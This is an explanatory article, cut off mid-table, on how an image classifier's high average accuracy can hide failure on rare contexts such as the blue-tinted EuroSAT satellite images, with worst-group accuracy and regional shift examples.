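# How good average accuracy can conceal an image classifier's failure in a rare context, such as a colour cast

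## What is an image context, and what does an accuracy figure average over?

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. People usually judge it by its average accuracy, which is the share of test images, with known correct labels, that it labels correctly. That figure can be high while the classifier fails on many of the images taken under some uncommon condition, such as haze, because those images are only a small part of the test. Another such condition is a blue tint, which affects roughly 3% of the images in EuroSAT, a public collection of 27,000 satellite images in ten classes of land use and land cover. *A Survey of Identification and Mitigation of Machine Learning Algorithmic Biases* (Risser, Picard and colleagues, 2022) traces the tint to an automatic processing step.

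### Training and scoring

Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers. A training program sets those numbers by running labelled images through the network, computing a loss (a number that grows as the answers get worse) and adjusting the network slightly in whichever direction lowers the average loss. It repeats this many thousands of times. Nobody specifies what a river is, so the network can learn any pattern in the pixels that lowers the loss, even one unrelated to rivers.

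A network this flexible can simply memorise its training images, so its score on them is nearly worthless as a forecast. The usual remedy is the holdout method, which Raschka (2018) sets out in *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning*: split the labelled images at random, typically two thirds for training and one third for testing, train on the first part and score on the second. With $n$ test images,

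$$\text{average accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[h(x_i)=y_i\right]$$

where $h(x_i)$ is the label the classifier gives to image $x_i$, $y_i$ is the correct label, and the bracketed term is 1 when the two agree and 0 when they don't. If a classifier gets 8,640 of 9,000 test images right (invented numbers, for illustration), its average accuracy is 96%. Each image counts for exactly $1/n$, hazy or clear, and the sum keeps no record of which was which.

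*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) lists three assumptions that determine how far the 96% can be trusted. The test images must be independent of the model, they must be independent draws from a single distribution, and there must be enough of them. If these hold, 96% is a fair estimate of accuracy on further images from that distribution. "Distribution" here means the whole supply of images, in which each kind of scene, season, sensor and weather appears at its own rate, so the estimate no longer applies if those rates change.

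### One river under two tints

Take a satellite image a few hundred metres across, in which a river bends between a wood and a pasture. In ordinary light, going by the guide to reading such images from NASA Earth Observatory, the water is black or dark blue, the trees are very dark green and the grass is pale green. Now add scattered light between the ground and the camera. Air molecules and fine dust scatter short wavelengths more than long ones, so extra blue light reaches the camera from the air itself. Everything in the image turns bluer, the dark water most noticeably. This is also why colour photographs from high altitude look blue, as University of Twente's *Atmospheric Scattering* explains. (Thick haze with larger droplets in it scatters all colours about equally and looks pale grey or white instead.)

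When the sun is low, its light passes through more air and loses much of its blue, so the grass in the same scene looks yellower and the trees look brownish.

Haze or low sun can change how a river looks in an image, but "river" is still the correct label. The river, wood and pasture are the image's content. Haze and low sun are part of its context, which includes any condition of taking or processing the image that does not change the correct label. A colour cast is a tint over the whole image, whether it comes from the atmosphere, the light, the sensor or the processing. The blueness of the pixels is a nuisance variable, a property of the image that varies with the context and should not affect the classifier's answer.

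The classifier receives only pixel values. For example, a patch of the river might have values of 20 red, 30 green and 45 blue (on a scale up to 255) on the clear day, and 25, 40 and 75 through the scattered light. The classifier can't tell from the 75 alone how much of the blue came from the water and how much from the air.

What counts as a nuisance depends on the task. Blueness is a distraction when mapping rivers but useful evidence when mapping haze. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) formalises this division by treating an image as generated from core features, which are specific to the label, and attributes, which are not.

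Contexts can also differ in their pixel values without looking different. EuroSAT's images come from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, whose cameras share one design. In *Recent improvements of MSI radiometric calibration*, Lafrance, Hillairet and colleagues (2025) nonetheless found that the newest camera, on Sentinel-2C, gave higher readings than the one on Sentinel-2A, and they proposed a correction of about 1.1% in most spectral bands. Between Sentinel-2B and Sentinel-2A, the difference in one band at the edge of the infrared exceeded 3% for all five surfaces they simulated.

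A group, or subpopulation, is the set of images that share a context, or that share both a context and a label. EuroSAT has two groups if we sort it by tint alone, and up to twenty if we sort it by tint and label. Much of the research on groups uses Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by pasting photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. Its two labels (waterbird and landbird) and two backgrounds make four groups. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

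### Three kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of datasets with realistic shifts, write both sides as mixtures:

$$P_{\text{train}}=\sum_{g} q_g^{\text{train}}\,P_g \qquad\qquad P_{\text{use}}=\sum_{g} q_g^{\text{use}}\,P_g$$

Here $P_g$ is the distribution of images within group $g$, and $q_g$ is that group's share of the whole.

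A context's share of the training data may be zero. This happened to Sentinel-2 users on 25 January 2022, when the European Space Agency (ESA) changed its processing. According to ESA's *Level 2A Algorithms and Products*, the stored pixel values rose by a constant, initially 1,000 counts in every band, to make room for the slightly negative readings that very dark surfaces can produce. For example, a patch of dark water stored as 300 in early January would be stored as 1,300 in February, even if the water had not changed. Microsoft Planetary Computer, which hosts a copy of the archive, warns that a model trained on the old images will give incorrect results on the new ones unless somebody adjusts the new images first. In this case the adjustment is easy, because ESA announced the change and its size, so users can subtract 1,000.

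In a subpopulation shift, every context is present in training and only the shares change. *Distribution Shifts at Scale*, by Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues, describes the typical satellite case, in which some season, region or acquisition condition is scarce in the training images and common in the images the model is later used on. Koh and colleagues tested a land-use classifier on satellite images from different regions, and it was right on 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa. The model dates from 2020 and these levels are of historical interest only, but they show how overall accuracy depends on each region's share of the images. With the same model, a user whose images came half from the Americas and half from Africa would see about 44% accuracy, and one who worked only in Africa would see 32.8%.

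A spurious correlation is a link between a nuisance variable and the label that holds in the training data but not in general. It can break even when the share of each context and the share of each label stay fixed. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that haze happened to lie over the river valleys when a satellite collected the training images, and that the counts per 1,000 images were these:

| Group | Training | Use |
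| --- | --- | --- |
| Blue tint, river | 80 | 20 |
| Blue tint, other label | 20 | 80 |
| No tint, river | 120 | 180 |
| No tint, other label | 780 | 720 |

Both columns contain 100 blue images and 200 rivers. But in training 80% of the blue images show a river, while in use only 20% do, the same rate as among the untinted images. A classifier that answered "river" for every blue image would therefore be correct on 80 of the 100 blue images in training and 20 of the 100 in use. Risser and colleagues recount the textbook case, in which a network for telling wolves from huskies turned out to rely on whether there was snow in the background.

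These categories overlap in some cases. If each row of the table is a group, the table also describes a change in group shares, which is why Yang and colleagues classify spurious correlation as a kind of subpopulation shift. Koh and colleagues point out that a context can be so rare in training that it is hard to say whether it counts as absent or merely scarce. A tint on 3% of images is not quite that rare, but if the tinted images were spread evenly over ten labels, each tinted group would have 0.3% of the images.

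### Worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy weights each group by its share of the test set. Worst-group accuracy ignores the shares: work out the accuracy inside each group separately, and report the lowest. In the notation of Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, with $P_g$ for the distribution of group $g$ as before,

$$\text{WGA}(h)=\min_{g\in\mathcal{G}}\ \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\left[h(x)=y\right]$$

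where $\mathcal{G}$ is the list of groups. On an actual test set, the probability becomes the fraction of the group's images that the classifier gets right.

Average accuracy is a weighted average of the groups' accuracies, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. Worst-group accuracy is therefore a lower bound on average accuracy under any pure subpopulation shift, where the groups' shares change but the groups themselves stay the same. Average accuracy equals this bound exactly when every image comes from the worst group. The bound doesn't apply if images come from a context that is missing from the list.

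Average and worst-group accuracy can differ widely. On Waterbirds, a standard network that Sagawa and colleagues trained in 2019 had an average test accuracy of 97.3% and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise hair colour in celebrity portraits, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Blond men make up about 1% of CelebA's images, according to *Mind the GAP* (2024). Researchers have since narrowed the gap considerably with methods designed to do so. Wang and colleagues reported an average worst-group accuracy of 87.0% over benchmarks that include both datasets.

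Worst-group accuracy is noisy when groups are small, since one extra error in a group of 20 test images lowers that group's accuracy by five percentage points. Yang and colleagues, who trained more than 10,000 models on 12 datasets, also found that gains in worst-group accuracy can come with losses on other measures, such as worst-class precision (precision is the share of a label's predictions that are correct). The most important limitation is that someone must first define the groups, so a test set that doesn't record tint can't be used to calculate worst-group accuracy by tint.

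### Why a random test set inherits the training set's contexts

A random split gives every image the same chance of landing in the test set, whatever its context, so each context's expected share is the same in the training and test sets. In a large collection, the actual shares stay close to the expected one. If 810 of 27,000 images (3%) are blue and 9,000 are drawn at random for testing, the test set will contain 270 blue images on average. About 95% of draws will contain between 244 and 296, or 2.7% to 3.3% of the test set.

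A random split is more likely to give the training and test sets different shares of each class when the dataset is small. Raschka splits a classic set of 150 iris flowers, 50 from each of three species, and shows a random draw that puts 38, 28 and 34 of them in the training set and 12, 22 and 16 in the test set. Stratified splitting, the common remedy, makes the class shares match. It doesn't deliberately balance tint or haze, but in a dataset as large as EuroSAT, chance alone keeps their shares similar in both sets.

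So a context that is missing from the collection is missing from both the training set and the test set, and one that is rare in training is also rare in the test. The links between context and label carry over too. If 80% of the blue training images show rivers, so will about 80% of the blue test images, and a classifier that has learned to label every blue image "river" will be right on about 80% of them in both sets. Risser and colleagues point out that shortcuts in general can raise accuracy on both sets even though the rule behind them is false.

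With satellite images, the training and test sets can be even more alike, because neighbouring images tend to share both weather and landscape, and a random split can put one in training and the next in the test. *Mission Critical* (2024), a position paper on machine learning with satellite data, notes that many recent papers split their images this way, and warns that the result will probably overstate performance elsewhere if the labels cluster geographically. *How Many Independent Samples Does a Satellite Image Contain?* (2026) cites several studies in which models scored higher on randomly held-out data than on test data geographically separated from the training data.

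## What went wrong with the blue-tinted images in EuroSAT?

Helber, Bischke and colleagues (2017) knew that some images in the EuroSAT dataset had a colour cast, and left them in on purpose. They explain in *EuroSAT* that they had not corrected the images for atmospheric effects and wanted classifiers to learn the tinted cases too. To check how well this worked, Risser and colleagues later trained several networks to tell rivers from highways, and found a considerably higher error rate on the tinted images than on the rest.

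### The dataset and its tint

Helber and colleagues cut EuroSAT's images out of larger pictures that the Sentinel-2A satellite took around cities in 34 European countries, at all times of year and with little cloud. Each image is 64 by 64 pixels at 10 metres per pixel, so it covers a square 640 metres across, and a road 30 metres wide is three pixels wide. The ten classes are annual crops, permanent crops (such as orchards and vineyards), pasture, forest, herbaceous vegetation, highway, industrial buildings, residential buildings, river, and sea or lake. Each has 2,000 to 3,000 images. The team checked the whole collection several times and removed mislabelled images and those full of snow or ice.

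The satellite measures light in 13 spectral bands. The colour version of EuroSAT, which most people use, keeps only red, green and blue. Three of the ten discarded bands mainly help correct for the atmosphere, so a classifier using the colour version lacks the measurements best suited to telling haze from ground.

Helber and colleagues trained their best network on 80% of the images, and it classified 98.57% of the rest correctly. It sometimes confused one kind of farmland with another, and highways with rivers.

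*From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) still describes EuroSAT as a widely used benchmark, and the variety of colour within its classes may still cause errors. In *Instruction Distillation* (2026), the model Gemma reached 27.8% accuracy on EuroSAT when given a few labelled example images, and 89.2% when given written descriptions of the classes. The paper attributes the lower score to the examples chosen for each image, which often resembled it in colour but not in the features that identify land use.

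About 3% of the images have a tint that Risser and colleagues call a blue veil. They attribute it to uncommon atmospheric conditions, which become especially noticeable when software converts the satellite's measurements into a visible picture. Blueness is also a sign of water, so they suspected that the tint could lead a classifier to label dry land as water.

### How the researchers found it

EuroSAT has no column for tint, so Risser and colleagues started from a trained model and estimated how much each training image had influenced it. The model was a simple four-layer convolutional network, a type of network that passes small filters across the image.

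This is an influence analysis. It estimates how a trained model would change if someone removed one image from the training set, and it does so without retraining. At the end of training, each image still pulls the network's parameters towards values that would suit that image better, but the pulls roughly cancel out. Take one image away and they no longer cancel, so the parameters would settle somewhere slightly different. To a first approximation the move is

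$$\theta_{-z}-\theta \approx \frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1} g_z$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters after training on all $n$ images and $\theta_{-z}$ for the parameters without image $z$. The gradient $g_z$ describes how the loss on image $z$ changes as each parameter changes. $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves around $\theta$.

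An image gets a high score if it pulls strongly on the parameters, or if it pulls them in a direction where the other images barely constrain them. One ordinary forest image among thousands scores low because the other forest images would hold the parameters in place without it. The formula is only a rough guide for deep networks, because their training rarely ends at an exact minimum and $H$ is so large that in practice people approximate it.

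Risser and colleagues took their version of the method from *Leveraging Influence Functions for Dataset Exploration and Cleaning* (Picard, Vigouroux and colleagues, 2022), which describes it as a way to pick out problem images for an expert to check. Picard and colleagues used it to find mislabelled photographs, among other things. In EuroSAT, too, somebody has to look at a high-scoring image to find out whether it shows a rare context, has a wrong label or is just difficult.

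Of the 25 most influential training images, 7 were tinted. A random draw of 25 would contain fewer than one tinted image on average, and the chance of drawing 7 or more is below 1 in 100,000. This slightly overstates the evidence, since the researchers noticed the tint after looking at the images and could have noticed some other shared feature instead. Still, the excess is far too large to dismiss. They concluded that tinted images were hard to train on, or at least that the network used different features to classify them. The other 18 images had no tint, so the ranking alone could not separate the tinted group.

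For that they used colour. They converted each image from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and value. Hue is the position on the colour wheel, saturation is the strength of the colour, and value is its brightness. Here is why this helps, with invented pixel values except for the river's, which come from the earlier example:

| Pixel | Red, green, blue | Hue | Value (out of 255) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
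| River, no tint | 20, 30, 45 | 216° (blue) | 45 |
| Pasture, no tint | 90, 120, 70 | 96° (green) | 120 |
| Pasture, strong blue tint | 100, 140, 160 | 200° (blue) | 160 |

The tint moves the pasture's hue most of the way to the river's, so the two would be hard to tell apart by hue alone. They still differ in brightness, because the river is dark and the tinted pasture isn't. Risser and colleagues likewise describe the tinted images as blue and fairly luminous, though their text apparently swaps the channels, attributing the blueness to value and the brightness to hue.

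They then ran spectral clustering on the converted images. This algorithm scores how similar each pair of images is and treats the scores as the strengths of links in a network. It then uses the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the scores to look for a division of the network that cuts as few strong links as possible. It needs no class labels. The algorithm produced three clusters: ordinary-looking images, images mostly of large dark rivers, and the tinted images.

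The procedure was only partly automatic. The influence scores narrowed the search to a couple of dozen images, but a person recognised the tint and chose a colour representation that would make it stand out. A condition that is harder to see, such as a small change in sensor calibration, might not have been noticed at that point. The journal version of the study, *Detecting and Processing Unsuspected Sensitive Variables for Robust Machine Learning* (2023), presents the steps as a general pipeline for finding and treating unsuspected nuisance variables.

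### River against highway

Risser and colleagues then compared error rates on the tinted images and the rest. They narrowed the task to telling rivers from highways, the two classes on which their ten-class models did worst. This also left few tinted images to train on, which they considered closer to conditions in industry.

| Set | Images | Tinted | Tinted share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training | 3,750 | 123 | 3.3% |
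| Test | 1,250 | 63 | 5.0% |

They trained the four-layer network, VGG-16 (an older and much larger convolutional network) and ResNet18 (an 18-layer network with shortcut connections between its layers). They trained for 50 epochs, or passes through the training images, and repeated each configuration ten times. Their box plots show a considerably higher error rate on tinted images than on the others, but they don't state the size of the gap in the text. ResNet18 did best on the tinted images, so they used it for everything that followed.

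I trust the direction of this result more than its size, because the group has only 63 test images and a single image changes its error rate by 1.6 percentage points.

The ten repetitions show how much the outcome depends on the random start of training, but they add no tinted images. The test set also has more tinted images than a random quarter of all the images would usually contain (about 47).

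The comparison can't show that the tint itself caused the errors. EuroSAT's images are cut from larger pictures, so a hazy day over one city could tint many images that also share a season, a landscape and a style of road building, any of which might make them harder to classify. The box plots also don't separate rivers from highways within the tinted group. Separating them would be a simple way to test whether the tint makes land look like water, because most of the extra errors should then be highways labelled "river".

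### Five phases of training

Risser and colleagues then trained ResNet18 for much longer and followed the loss on all images and on tinted images separately. The loss here is binary cross-entropy, which for one image is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. It is about 0.1 when $p$ is 0.9 and about 2.3 when $p$ is 0.1. They divide a typical run into five phases:

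| Phase | Epochs | What happened to the loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 to 12 | It fell on all the curves, after a slight rise on tinted images in the first four epochs |
| B | 12 to 18 | It had levelled off on the training set as a whole but was still falling on the tinted training images |
| C | 18 to about 50 | It was flat on the training set and still falling on the test set as a whole |
| D | About 50 to 145 | It was flat on the test set as a whole and still falling, unevenly, on the tinted test images |
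| E | After 145 | It rose on the tinted test images as the network began to overfit them |

Someone who watched only the training loss would stop at the start of phase B, around epoch 12. The more usual practice, early stopping, is to stop when the loss on images outside the training set levels off, which here means the end of phase C. At that point the loss on tinted test images was still much higher than on the others. The loss on tinted images was lowest at epoch 145, after about three times as much training as early stopping would have allowed and twelve times as much as someone watching only the training loss would have done.

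Both rules fail because tinted images make up just 3.3% of the training set. If their average loss fell from 0.6 to 0.3 (invented numbers), the loss over the whole training set would fall by only 0.01, and its plotted curve would look flat.

Phase D is harder to explain. By then the training curves had been stable for dozens of epochs, yet the network kept improving on tinted images outside the training set. The curves show this late improvement but not its cause. They also measure loss rather than errors, and loss can fall without any wrong answers being corrected if the network becomes more confident in answers that were already right.

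### Four attempted repairs

The first repair was to reweight the training images, so that some counted for more in the loss. It had little effect on the gap. Risser and colleagues chose the weights to bring a measure called disparate impact to 1. For this task, it can be written as

$$\text{disparate impact}=\frac{\Pr(\text{answer is "river"}\mid\text{tinted})}{\Pr(\text{answer is "river"}\mid\text{not tinted})}$$

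Disparate impact comes from US rules on discrimination and compares how often two groups receive a favourable decision, whether or not the decisions are correct. Suppose the tinted and untinted groups each contain 50 rivers and 50 highways (invented numbers again). The classifier answers "river" for 30 rivers and 20 highways in the tinted group, and for 48 rivers and 2 highways in the untinted group. Both groups get 50 "river" answers, so disparate impact is 1, but the classifier makes 40 errors on the tinted images and 4 on the untinted ones. Risser and colleagues also concluded that a repair has to target the measure that revealed the problem. Their result is therefore weak evidence against reweighting in general, since weights chosen to equalise the error rates might have done better.

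The next two repairs started from a ResNet18 already trained on ImageNet, a very large collection of everyday photographs. In one, the researchers trained only the last layer on EuroSAT and froze the rest, with an effect they call disastrous. The last layer could only recombine features that the network had learned from photographs of objects. In the other, they trained every layer, which is called fine-tuning, and stopped after 5 epochs to avoid overfitting. This worked very well on the tinted images.

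In the last repair, training started from random parameters, with no pretraining, and stopped when the network began to overfit the tinted images, as at the end of phase D. The results were similar to those of fine-tuning.

The researchers seem to have used the test set to choose that stopping point. The study describes a training set and a test set but no validation set, and the curve with its minimum at epoch 145 is a test curve. If they used the same 63 images to pick the epoch and to calculate the score, the score is too favourable, because the lowest point on a noisy curve is partly due to luck. A separate validation set would fix this, but it would need its own tinted images, and the whole river-and-highway task had only 186 of them.

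Fine-tuning looks like the better fix in practice. It took 5 epochs instead of about 145, and it didn't require anyone to know which images were tinted. It was also already standard. Helber and colleagues had fine-tuned the network that scored 98.57%, and found that this raised overall accuracy by about two percentage points over a random start. Risser and colleagues measured the large gap in networks trained from scratch, so it isn't a measure of the gap in the network that scored 98.57%.

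### Could the labels be at fault?

When a classifier's prediction for a tinted image disagrees with the label, the classifier is wrong only if the label is right. A river and a highway can both look like a thin line across a 640-metre square, and a tint that lowers the contrast might leave even a careful person unsure which one it is. Two studies from 2026 looked at EuroSAT's labels, though neither was about tint.

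In *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification in remote sensing*, Kröber, Hoxha and Roscher (2026) tested three methods for finding wrong labels. They assumed that EuroSAT's original labels were almost free of errors, and deliberately corrupted between 10% and 70% of the training labels in a sample of 2,700 images. At low levels of corruption, the methods flagged more uncorrupted labels on EuroSAT than on UCMerced, a set of aerial photographs. One plausible explanation, the researchers suggest, is that EuroSAT had slightly more wrong labels to begin with than they had assumed, and the methods found some of them.

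In *Understanding Label Errors and Ambiguous Samples in Earth Observation Benchmarks*, a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, Chen (2026) looked for label errors in EuroSAT. Chen divided the 27,000 images into five parts and trained five networks, each on four of the parts, so that every image could get a prediction from a network that had not trained on it. A program then flagged 425 images whose labels received very low probability from the networks. Chen looked at each one and judged 56 labels clearly wrong, 149 ambiguous and 220 acceptable. Several of the most suspicious images were labelled "river" but looked more like highways.

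The wrong and ambiguous labels total 205 images, or 0.76% of the dataset. If they were spread evenly, they would affect about one of the 186 tinted rivers and highways, far too few to explain a large gap. If they were all among the roughly 810 tinted images, a quarter of that group would have a doubtful label. The true share is presumably somewhere between, but Chen's categories don't include tint. The only reviewer worked from the colour images alone and could see the network's prediction, so a tint that caused the network to misclassify an image might have misled the reviewer too.

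Chen also tested the effect of cleaning the training set. Removing the wrong and ambiguous images raised test accuracy from 96.84% to 97.23%, and the share of rivers that the network recognised from 90.93% to 98.13%. Removing every flagged image, including those with acceptable labels, lowered accuracy to 96.35%. These differences are small and come from one split of the data, and results varied by about as much between splits. Even so, if a network tends to give the correct labels of tinted images low probability, a program that automatically deletes images with low-probability labels will make the tint even rarer in training.

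Chen has published the identifiers and verdicts for all 425 images, so anyone who repeats the colour clustering could count how many of them are tinted.

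## How can a model fail on much of a context and still score well?

A classifier that gets every tinted image wrong can still score 97%, as long as tinted images are 3% of the test and it gets everything else right. This follows from the definition of average accuracy. Sort the test images into groups, with each image in exactly one group, and count the correct answers group by group. If group $g$ holds a share $q_g$ of the images, and the classifier is right on a fraction $a_g$ of them, then

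$$\text{average accuracy}=\sum_g q_g\,a_g$$

### The most that a group can cost

Suppose there are just two groups, tinted images (share $q$, accuracy $a_t$) and ordinary ones (accuracy $a_o$). The sum becomes

$$\text{average accuracy}=(1-q)\,a_o+q\,a_t=a_o-q\,(a_o-a_t)$$

So the average is lower than the accuracy on ordinary images by the gap in accuracy between the two groups multiplied by $q$, the share of images that are tinted. The gap can't exceed 1, so the loss can't exceed $q$. If 3% of images are tinted, failing on all of them lowers the average by at most three percentage points. Tinted rivers alone make up perhaps 0.3% of the images, so failing on all of those lowers it by at most 0.3 points, which is less than Chen gained by removing doubtful labels from the training set.

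The formula also works backwards. Given a published average accuracy $A$, the lowest possible accuracy on the tinted group is the one we get by assuming that every error fell on a tinted image:

$$a_t\;\ge\;1-\frac{1-A}{q}$$

Helber and colleagues' best network scored 98.57% on EuroSAT, so it misclassified 1.43% of the images it was tested on. If 3% of the test images were tinted, its accuracy on the tinted ones was between 52% and 100%. The true figure is probably well above 52%, but we can't calculate it from the published average. With the same share of tinted images, a model that scored 97% or less could have misclassified all of them.

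### Choosing between two models

People also use average accuracy to choose between models, and a small group can matter more in that choice than expected for its size. The two models below are invented for illustration. The test has 10,000 images, 3% of them tinted.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 99% | 97% |
| Accuracy on tinted images | 40% | 90% |
| Errors on 9,700 ordinary images | 97 | 291 |
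| Errors on 300 tinted images | 180 | 30 |
| Total errors | 277 | 321 |
| Average accuracy | 97.2% | 96.8% |

Anyone choosing by average accuracy would choose model A, which is wrong on 60% of the tinted images. It leads by only two percentage points on ordinary images, but there are 32 times as many ordinary images as tinted ones.

Model A's lead depends on the tinted share. Each additional percentage point of tinted images costs A 0.59 points of average accuracy and costs B 0.07. The two models tie when the share is

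$$q^{*}=\frac{a_o^A-a_o^B}{(a_o^A-a_o^B)+(a_t^B-a_t^A)}=\frac{2}{2+50}\approx 3.8\%$$

Above that, B is ahead. If 40% of the images were tinted, A would score 75.4% and B 94.2%.

The 3.8% threshold is so close to 3% that a small change in the share of tinted images can change which model scores higher. In Risser and colleagues' task of telling rivers from highways, 3.3% of the training images and 5.0% of the test images were tinted. Model A would be more accurate than B at the training share (97.1% to 96.8%), but less accurate at the test share (96.0% to 96.6%). In a test set that small, chance differences in how the images were split could decide which model looks better.

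### Measured gaps between regions

Real satellite classifiers show gaps of this kind between parts of the world. FMoW-WILDS, one of the datasets in the collection by Koh and colleagues, asks a model to assign each image to one of 62 kinds of building or land use. The training set has 76,863 images from 2002 to 2013, and the main test set has 22,108 images from 2016 to 2018. Both cover five regions. Here is how a network with ordinary training did in 2021:

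| Region | Accuracy, familiar years | Accuracy, later years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Africa | 69.1% | 32.3% |
| Americas | 61.4% | 55.7% |
| Asia | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Europe | 58.4% | 55.6% |
| Oceania | 69.9% | 59.1% |
| All images | 59.7% | 53.0% |

(The 32.8% for Africa quoted earlier comes from the same paper's opening figure, which differs slightly from its detailed results.)

On the later images, accuracy in Africa was more than 23 points lower than in any other region. Yet the average was 53.0%, less than three points below the accuracy in Asia, so African images must make up only a little over a tenth of the test set.

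The results for the training years are perhaps more worrying. In those years, Africa was one of the model's two best regions, and the lowest regional accuracy was within two points of the average. Someone who tested only on images from those years would have had no reason to worry about Africa, even after calculating accuracy by region.

To find the cause, Koh and colleagues trained another model on the same number of images, but took half of them from 2013 to 2018. On the later test images, its accuracy in the worst region was 48.6%, so most of the original shortfall came from the shift and not from African images being intrinsically hard. A shortage of training images doesn't explain it either, since Oceania also had few and did well. Part of the drop may come from a different mix of labels. The African images include far fewer recreational facilities and many more single-unit homes than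 images from elsewhere, and a model can lose accuracy when the mix changes even if each kind of building looks the same.

A region is also a fairly broad group. *OT on the Map* (2026), a study of how satellite data differ from place to place, sorts the FMoW-WILDS images by country because they vary so much within each continent. The 32.3% accuracy for Africa is therefore an average too, and accuracy was presumably lower in some countries.

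The regional gap persists in recent work. In *Chaos Is a LADDER* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), ordinary training reached 46.7% accuracy on average and 30.7% in the worst region. Their method, LADDER, trains a separate classifier for each source year and gives more weight to the years whose images most resemble the new ones. It reached 50.2% on average and 31.5% in the worst region. The average rose by 3.5 points, but the worst region rose by only 0.8, which is less than the usual variation between training runs. The gap therefore widened from 16.0 points to 18.7. These accuracy levels aren't comparable with those of Koh and colleagues, who used a different network.

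*Proposal2Adapter* (Kamakshidasan, Tang and Tasdizen, 2026) reports higher scores. Its method starts from CLIP, a model pretrained on a huge collection of captioned images, and adjusts it to a new region and year using a handful of unlabelled images from that region and year. It reached 59.0% overall and 46.5% in the worst region. A rival method, DA-MergeLoRA, did better in the worst region but worse overall. This is a real example of the choice between A and B, since the better method depends on which figure you care about.

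FMoW-WILDS has only five regions, and two of them have few images. To study geographic shift more thoroughly, Al-Emadi, Yang and Ofli (2025) built a large dataset called DSGR (Domain Shift across Geographic Regions), described in *Analysing Satellite Imagery Classification under Spatial Domain Shift across Geographic Regions*. They were particularly concerned about the scarcity of images from Africa and Oceania. They tested recent methods for domain generalisation, which means training a model to work on kinds of data it has never seen, and found that the methods all performed about equally and rather weakly. Ordinary training on top of CLIP was highly competitive and beat even recent specialised methods. But a method can rank first and still do much worse in some regions than in others.

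A few common labels can keep an average high, just as a common context can. *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model* (2026) covers a crop-mapping model trained on data from the United States and tested on three continents. Its overall accuracy fell from 64.6% to 40.2% as the test areas became less like the training data, with the steepest losses on the less common crops. On Canadian scenes its overall accuracy was middling, because the model recognised the few kinds of land cover that fill most of each scene. But the same scenes had the lowest score of all on macro-F1, which gives every class equal weight.

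### Accuracy on the line

Models A and B are invented, so they don't show whether such pairs are common. Pairs like them would be rare if the models that do best on ordinary images usually also did best on unusual ones.

There is good evidence for something close to this. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks. They tested the models on held-out data from the training distribution (familiar data) and on data from a different distribution (shifted data), and then plotted one accuracy against the other. For many pairs of datasets the points fell very close to a straight line:

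$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on shifted data})\approx \alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on familiar data})$$

The probit function, $\Phi^{-1}$, turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that a straight line can't go past those limits.

On FMoW-WILDS, the line accounted for 98.4% of the variation among 162 models ($R^2=0.984$). Models generally lost accuracy on the shifted data but kept roughly the same ranking. On the datasets where Miller and colleagues checked, changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line.

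If this held for tinted images, model A would do better on them than model B, and choosing by average accuracy would be safe. But the finding concerns the order of the models, not how much their accuracy drops, so every model on the line could be failing badly in Africa. The finding also describes models with a wide range of accuracies, and a trend that is clear across that range can still be a poor guide to which of two models is better when their scores differ by less than half a point.

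The line also doesn't hold for some data. In Camelyon17-WILDS, a set of microscope images of tissue, a model has to detect tumours in slides from a hospital it hasn't trained on. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one.

### Subsets where the relation reverses

Researchers have often taken accuracy on the line as a sign that spurious correlations do little harm in practice. A model that relies on a spurious correlation gains accuracy on familiar data but loses it where the correlation fails. They argue that if many models relied on such correlations, the points on a plot of these two accuracies would slope downwards or scatter.

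Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues dispute this inference in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025). Every point on such a plot is an average over all the shifted images, so a rising line could conceal a large group of images on which better models do worse. They built OODSelect, a procedure that searches for such groups.

They first train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same familiar data, up to 4,200 for one dataset. They then record which shifted images each model gets right. Finally, they choose a subset of a given size $S$ so that accuracy on the subset has the lowest possible correlation with accuracy on familiar data. There are far too many subsets to try them all, so they give each image $j$ a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1 and adjust the weights by gradient descent to minimise

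$$\text{corr}\left(\text{acc}_{\text{familiar}},\ \text{acc}_{\text{subset}}(s)\right)+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

where the last term, whose strength is $\lambda$, keeps the total weight close to $S$.

If three models have 80%, 85% and 90% accuracy on familiar data, an image that only the 80% model gets right lowers the correlation, and one that only the 90% model gets right raises it. An image that all three get wrong doesn't distinguish between them. The search therefore collects images that weaker models get right and stronger ones get wrong.

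Salaudeen and colleagues count a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversal. These are the largest subsets that met this standard in their image datasets:

| Shifted images | Number | Correlation, all images | Largest subset with a reversal | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chest X-rays from a new source | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
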